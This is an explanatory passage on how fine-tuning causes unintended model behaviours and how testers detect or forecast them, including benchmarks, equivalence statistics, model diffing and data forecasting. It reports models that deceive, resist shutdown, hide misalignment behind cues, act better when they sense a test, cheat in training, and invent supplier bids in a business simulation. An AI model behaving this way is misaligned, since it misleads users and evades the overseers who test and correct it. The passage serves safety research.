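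EMERGE leaves out test items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on insecure code that then writes malware, for example, has only learned what it was taught. EMERGE also leaves out sycophancy for models trained to be sycophantic, and hallucination for those trained to hallucinate. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, it drops that behaviour from the dataset's score. For insecure code, 98% of the items remained, but only half did for the hallucination dataset, which covers many subjects.

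EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, records refusals separately, and measures capability with tests of science, school mathematics and instruction following. It flags any model whose capability fell by more than five points while its misbehaviour rose.

Even after these corrections, the harmful datasets had a clear effect. The average shift was 0.233 for models trained on them and −0.023 for the controls.

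| Behaviour | Shift after harmful data | Shift after control data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans or human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |

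Lost capability explains little of these shifts. Models trained on harmful data lost 1.4 points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.1. Ministral-3-14B may be an exception, since it had the largest average shift (0.565) and also lost 6.7 points.

Ministral was also the only model that changed much after control training. Its shift was 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Secure code is the only control that doesn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code on Ministral may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

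At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001. But the datasets meant to teach hallucination and sycophancy barely changed those behaviours in this model either, at least on the few test items available, so the test can't show whether learning them would have affected its other behaviours. The researchers suggest that LoRA had little effect because it changed attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

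Measuring eight behaviours also revealed changes that a single misalignment rate had missed. On the eight open-ended questions from the first experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. EMERGE measured an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination after training on insecure code and 0.31 in deception after training on wrong mathematics.

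The scores for deception and for help with weapons are less certain than the others. The two judges' agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.30 for both on weapons, though the comparison used few answers. Random judging errors wouldn't explain why the harmful and control models differ so much in deception, but errors that depend on an answer's style might. The study also trained each model only once on each dataset, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs. EMERGE covers only misbehaviour, so it would not detect a harmless false belief or a political shift.

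### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester collects n answers from a fine-tuned model and none is bad. If the true rate of bad answers is p, and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing no cases in n tests falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the use of this "rule of three" in medicine, where a trial with no complications doesn't show that a treatment has no risk.

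If a tester finds no bad answers among 300, the upper limit on the true rate of bad answers is about 1%. That rate could still be 0.9%, which would mean 9,000 bad answers in a million conversations. The tester would need about 30,000 clean answers to lower the limit to 0.01%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Suppose someone asks eight questions 100 times each and gets 800 good answers. For those eight questions, the average rate of bad answers is probably below 0.4%. But the sample size for judging other questions is only eight. Even if the tester picked the eight at random from a larger pool, up to 31% of the questions in that pool could reliably produce bad answers.

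*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed scoring method and any maximum number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

### When two scores look the same

The original model often gives some bad answers too, so the tester has to show that the rate has not risen. A common mistake is to conclude that the models are equal because an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. Suppose the original model gives no bad answers out of 300 and the fine-tuned model gives three. If the models were equally likely to give bad answers, all three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time, so the difference is not significant. But we would also expect this result if the rate had risen from zero to 1%.

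An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin m, and requires evidence against it. The tester chooses m in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one against an increase of m or more and one against an equally large decrease. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. With a margin of two points, an interval from −1.5 to 0.9 passes and one from −2.6 to 1.2 fails, though an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

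Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions such a test needs. The study concerned models compressed to save memory, but the same statistics apply to fine-tuning. If d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, the number needed is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of declaring them equivalent when their true accuracies are equal. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

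In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model answered the same 1,000 school mathematics problems, and their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. But d, the share of problems that one version got right and the other got wrong, was 17.7%: 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong, and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Showing that the two versions' accuracy was within two points would have taken 2,730 problems.

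Two models with the same average score can therefore differ on many answers. Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Someone looking for unsupported beliefs has to compare the answers one by one, then repeat the questions whose answers changed, since some will have changed by chance.

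The margin needs a justification too. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. That might suit exam results, but even one percentage point would be far too wide for dangerous advice, because it could allow the rate to rise from zero to 0.9%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one its data would support, so readers can decide whether it is small enough.

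### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

These statistics can't reveal a problem if the test leaves out the prompts that cause it. Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment *conditional* if it appears only when a prompt has something in common with the training data, as in the model that became misaligned when users mentioned fishing.

Further training can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored about the same as the original model on a test of truthfulness. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, 0.41% were misaligned. A tester would need about 730 answers in that format to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

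Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a dataset of 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary ones. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, then asked the trained models their names, using a format from the training data.

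Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler 31% of the time. With it, most of them almost never did unless the inoculation instruction was present, which raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some also often said they were Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which few testers would think to try because it forbids the behaviour.

Some kinds of training reduce conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the lies. When they repeated that instruction in testing, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the false answers lowered the rate to 3.1%,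 from 18.4% in an earlier run without it.

A developer who has the training data can build tests from it by putting unrelated questions into the same formats, instructions and subject matter. The original model and the control should get the same prompts, since an odd format might cause bad answers in any model. Dubiński and colleagues ran this check with the harmless instructions that had triggered misalignment in their inoculated insecure-code models, and neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a model trained on secure code became misaligned. Someone outside the company usually can't see the training data and would have to guess which cues to test.

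The type of task can matter as much as a test's wording. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work at Anthropic on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Safety training on conversations removed the model's misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Fine-tuning could make it better at recognising tests, so it might give fewer bad answers only because it notices tests more often. Asking more questions may not solve this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if a model uses a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

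A model can notice that it is being evaluated without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore uses an *activation oracle*, a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about internal activity. The researchers give the oracle a sample of the tested model's activity and ask whether that model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. They ask the question with the options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the last one.

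Oracles can also miss what a model has learned. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) examines models that had learned to use a secret word without revealing it. Training an oracle on such a model made the oracle worse at naming the word, although the word was still detectable in the oracle's own internal activity.

### Comparing the models' internal activity

A tester can also compare the two models' internal activity instead of writing more questions. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both models the openings of 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activity at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts.

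This average shows how the fine-tuned model's activity differs from the original model's, even when the text has nothing to do with the training. Minder and colleagues translated the difference into related words. They also enlarged the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model wrote. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a method for baking cakes.

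They then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. It was much worse at details, and gave a largely complete description of the training for 30% of the models when it had the results and 1% when it didn't.

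In these models, the trace is itself a small unsupported change, since learning about baking temperatures doesn't justify cake-related activity when the model processes unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the activity with the original model's, two of three models became better at predicting ordinary text. But the trace mainly shows the subject of the training, which a developer already knows, and may not show other changes, such as the model now describing invented rivers as real.

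Researchers have developed several other ways to compare models without a prepared list of questions:

- *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose scores rise most often on unrelated text. It found hidden training objectives in some harder cases where comparing internal activity had failed.
- Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, break down both models' activity into a shared set of directions and look for those that fine-tuning changed. In ten test models, including some with false facts and some with emergent misalignment, they found directions that caused the new behaviour.
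- Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe how two models' outputs differed. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features.

These methods can also find differences that don't matter or don't exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which the number of features that seemed to belong to only one model depended partly on the analysis tool's settings. A matched control can expose other false alarms. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared models' weights, internal activity and outputs to look for hidden behaviours, and none of the methods worked in every case. Two results looked like detections when compared with the original model, but the controls, which had no hidden behaviour,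 showed the same signs.

Finding no difference between the two models is also weak evidence that nothing changed. When Minder and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal amount of web text, their agent could no longer reliably identify the documents' subject, even though two of the three models still largely believed the false facts. Ordinary training for conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

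Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They taught small models one of three habits: using false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that the models showed a given habit about equally often. Activation oracles helped to identify the habit correctly 41.1% of the time, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had instead learned it by imitating another trained model's answers. An internal comparison may therefore detect the change in one model but miss it in another that behaves similarly in ordinary use.

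## Predicting side effects from the training data

By the time a developer tests a fine-tuned model, they have already paid for the training and may have released the model. It would therefore help to inspect the training data beforehand and predict what unintended changes it will cause.

A careful reader of the training data can predict the consequences it supports, such as the shorter life of a bakery's ovens in the cake example. To predict changes the data doesn't support, the reader also has to know how this kind of network responds to this kind of data.

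### Business training and dishonesty

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, reports that training the older model in business skills and in standing up to adversarial AI agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic discovered this after release, according to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

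Anthropic's explanation appears in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a retail business. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour that other recent models had shown there. Anthropic attributes the improvement to removing the business training. It says it monitors how different kinds of training affect its models' alignment, but it doesn't say how it traced the dishonesty to the business training or how large the effect was. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a careful reader of the training material would have predicted the problem.

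The correction made Opus 4.8 easier for scammers to fool and worse at negotiating with other agents. The model was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in text that the agent will read. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), suspects that removing the same training caused this vulnerability too. That is plausible, since both problems involve resisting manipulation, but confirming it would require a matched control.

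In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a way to restore the business skills without the dishonesty. That August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that a later model had set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. The result doesn't show whether business training was again the cause.

### A collection of 6,575 datasets

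Before 2026, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, which is too few to test a method of prediction properly. Ye and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used an automated search to find 6,575 more. Each has about 150 questions and answers and makes a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm
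- treating drink-driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- talking like someone from the 19th century
- becoming distressed when criticised
- favouring academic careers
- siding with a more advanced civilisation against humanity

They looked for datasets that met three criteria, with language models as judges.

| Criterion | What it requires | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
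| Elicitation | Training on the data makes the behaviour more common | They trained Qwen3 1.7B on the data, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored its answers to 75–96 test prompts from 0 to 1 |
| Naturalness | The data look like ordinary training data for an assistant | A GPT-5.6 model compared pairs of datasets, which gave each one a rating like a chess player's |
| Surprisingness | A reader would not expect the effect | Three GPT-5.6 models read the data and each picked one of the eight behaviours; the score is the share that picked wrongly |

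Many of the datasets were rated as natural as Tulu 3, a real collection of training data for assistants. The insecure code from the first experiments on emergent misalignment was rated far less natural. For 20% of the datasets, all three models failed to pick the right behaviour.

One of the datasets that misled all three includes advice on using up a rotisserie chicken, replacing the cumin in taco meat, and explaining to a child why we carry the one in 15 + 7. These topics have no obvious connection to drink-driving, but after training on the dataset, the model's average score for encouraging it was 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the original model. Ye and colleagues picked this dataset as an example because it looked especially natural, so it isn't typical of the collection.

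They trained five other models on the same data to see whether the effects depended on the model: two Llama models and three larger Qwen models, with up to 14 billion weights. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five. The effects that were hardest to predict carried over to the other models less often. When all three forecasting models had picked the right behaviour, 84% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 53% when none had. Still, the side effects seem to depend largely on the data rather than the particular model, so it is reasonable to try to predict them from the data.

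Some of the effects are weak, however. Ye and colleagues included a dataset if it raised the behaviour above the original model's normal range, but they later found that ordinary training data could also do this for some behaviours. This may also have inflated the transfer figures. For a second version of the collection, covering 18 behaviours, they therefore compared each dataset's effect with the effects in 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data, and required it to be clearly larger.

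Even under the stricter rule, only 66% of 540 datasets passed again when the researchers repeated the training. Scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.96, so most of the datasets that failed were probably close to the threshold. Predicting how strong an effect will be is therefore more useful than predicting whether a dataset will pass.

### Researchers and models as forecasters

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four researchers who missed an obvious test case. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes each. The researchers saw ten examples from a dataset at first and could open the rest.

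Most of the datasets caused more than one behaviour, so the researchers' choice counted as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused. Random guesses were therefore right about half the time. The table also shows the results when only the behaviour targeted by the search counts as correct.

| Forecaster | Any behaviour the data cause | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
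| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance by either measure. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, but its 86% is partly due to one answer. When it didn't name the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 43 of the 64 datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right for 67% of the datasets and would have beaten the researchers. The 57% is better evidence that the model could tell the datasets apart.

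Ye and colleagues think resistance to shutdown was so common because the original model often met questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Almost any fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with those questions. A forecaster could learn a general tendency like this from experience with other datasets, without finding any clue in the text.

Larger forecasting models were not always better. On the same 64 datasets, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6 succeeded 88% of the time in naming a behaviour that the data caused.

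### Why 63% is not the error rate for ordinary data

Ye and colleagues designed their search to find data with effects that readers wouldn't expect, so a test made from that data is bound to be hard. The 64 datasets varied in difficulty because the researchers took equal numbers from four levels of surprisingness, and a different mix would have produced a different average. People scored 27 points above chance when a model's free guesses had matched the behaviour well, and 8 points above chance when no guess had matched.

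The side effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict, because nobody has selected the data to hide them. For example, a reader might well suspect that training a model to drive hard bargains would make it less honest.

In other ways, the study's task was easier than a developer's. Every dataset had a side effect, and the answer was always on a list of eight, whereas a developer has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a side effect to find. The study also included no harmless datasets, so it can't show how often a forecaster would raise a false alarm.

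False alarms matter a lot if harmful side effects are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 datasets cause them, and a forecaster catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the harmless datasets. It will flag 16 harmful datasets, miss four, and flag 98 harmless ones, so only about one warning in seven will be right.

When a model named possible effects without the list, its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets in the collection and partly matched it for another 37%. This task is closer to what a developer would ask of a model, though these datasets also came from the search.

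### Projecting data onto persona vectors

A developer can also run the data through the original model and examine the internal activity that results. One way to do this is with *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Projecting the activity from the data onto this vector measures how far it points in that direction.

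Suppose the activity has only two dimensions and the sycophancy vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the training answers produce an average activity of (2, 1), their projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the model's own answers to the same questions average (1, 0.5), their projection is 1. The training answers are more sycophantic by this measure, so training on them may make the model more sycophantic.

The developer needs a vector for every trait of concern, so this check can't flag a trait that nobody listed. It also isn't designed to find new factual beliefs, such as one about a river. Even for character traits, it can miss important differences between datasets, as with the false-fact datasets that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' filters could not rank.

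### Simulating the training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a related method that doesn't need a separate vector for each trait. They averaged the original model's internal activity over the training examples, then added this average to its activity while it answered test questions. If a is the model's normal activity at some layer and h is the average for the data, the altered activity is

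a′ = a + αh

where α sets the strength. The altered answers are a forecast of how the model will answer after training.

They tested this on data that had made models favour a particular animal, place or politician, even though the examples seemed unrelated to it. Neither a keyword search of the data nor GPT-4o, which read it, found a connection. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

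| Favourite | Original model | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third got the direction right but missed most of the change, and the fourth got the direction wrong. The slanted data probably did little to cause New York's fall, because training on normal data reduced its share even further, to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the slanted data slightly favoured New York. The method is meant to simulate what is distinctive about the data, so it can miss changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

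Another difficulty is choosing the strength, α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome has no obvious way to choose the right value. With an average taken from 16 of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.4% at a strength of 1, 20.2% at 2 and 1.4% at 3. Strengths that high can make the model produce repetitive nonsense.

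The method was also unreliable for comparing different kinds of data. It predicted that Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers 52.1% of the time after training on ordinary instructions with no safety content, and 45.1% after training on secure code. The actual rates were 44.9% and 47.9%, so the method ranked the two datasets in the wrong order.

The panda forecast took only 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for the training. But the datasets consisted entirely of slanted examples, and Wang and colleagues expect forecasting to be harder when these are mixed with normal ones.

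### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues proposed an *overlap score* that measures how far fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that matter for safety. They describe it as a way to assess risk in advance, but it uses the actual change in the weights, so it can be computed only after training, though before safety testing. Awasthi and colleagues' tangent-space overlap instead depends on the gradients of the examples.

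The score relies on the *Fisher information matrix*, F, which records how strongly the model's answers respond to a small movement of the weights in each direction. To estimate it, Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to sensitive questions. If d is the change in the weights, the score is

dᵀFd

Suppose a model has two weights, and its safe answers are 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second. An update that changes the weights by d₁ and d₂ then scores 100d₁² + d₂². The updates (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) have the same length, but the first scores 1.25 and the second about 25. For real models, the matrix is far too large to calculate, so the researchers handled each weight matrix separately and randomly compressed it to 4,096 numbers.

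They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate their replies to 520 harmful requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the ratings after full fine-tuning.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.24 | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.77 | 2.15 | Low |
| 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 2.92 | Low |
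| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 3.42 | Low |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.70 | 3.68 | Not clearly higher than for benign data |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 3.78 | High |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 3.86 | High |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 3.98 | High |

The score identified the bad advice and the openly harmful examples, but a person reading those datasets could have done the same. A warning would have been most useful for the 100 selected instructions, which looked harmless but did about as much damage as the bad advice. The score did not clearly separate them from benign data, and Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression or the variety of the instructions may be the reason. The score also did poorly on the mathematics problems, which had low overlap but made Qwen much more harmful.

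With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. The researchers suspect that LoRA creates new important directions in the weights, which a matrix calculated from the original model would miss.

An earlier method picked the 100 selected instructions from a general collection by matching gradients, before the models trained on them, to predict which examples would be harmful. The prediction held for full fine-tuning, where these examples did more damage to both models than 100 random ones from the same collection. But it failed for Llama with LoRA, where the selected examples scored 1.18 and the random ones 1.31. Whether data are harmful can therefore depend on the training method, so reading the data may not be enough to predict harm.

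### Using forecasts to choose tests

A forecast is most useful for deciding what to test, since few people would think to ask about drink-driving after training a model on recipes. The tester could use several models to forecast possible effects from the data, then write questions about all of them. A false alarm would then add only a few unnecessary questions, so it would matter much less than if it led the developer to discard a dataset.

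Forecasts can also help find the cause of a problem. Companies train a model on many datasets together, and developers can't tell from a test of the finished model which one made it dishonest. If a forecaster had flagged the business material in advance, the developer could have trained a second copy without it and compared the two.

Developers can also try to predict side effects by fine-tuning a small model on the data first. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found using a model with 1.7 billion weights, 82% had the same effect on a model with 14 billion. But the researchers selected datasets that affected the small model, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how often data that seem harmless in a small model cause trouble in a large one. A developer would need to know that rate before relying on a small-model trial that found no side effects.

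A forecast and later tests can together catch more side effects than either alone. If the forecast misses 40% of side effects and the tests miss 30%, the two together miss only 12% if their mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes probably are related, because testers are unlikely to ask about an effect that no forecaster thought of. If the forecast also misses every effect that the tests miss, the combined figure stays at 30%. A developer can reduce this overlap by keeping some tests that don't depend on the forecast, such as a broad set of unrelated questions or a comparison of the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. A forecast of no side effects is a poor reason to test less, because the testing would then depend on the forecast being right.
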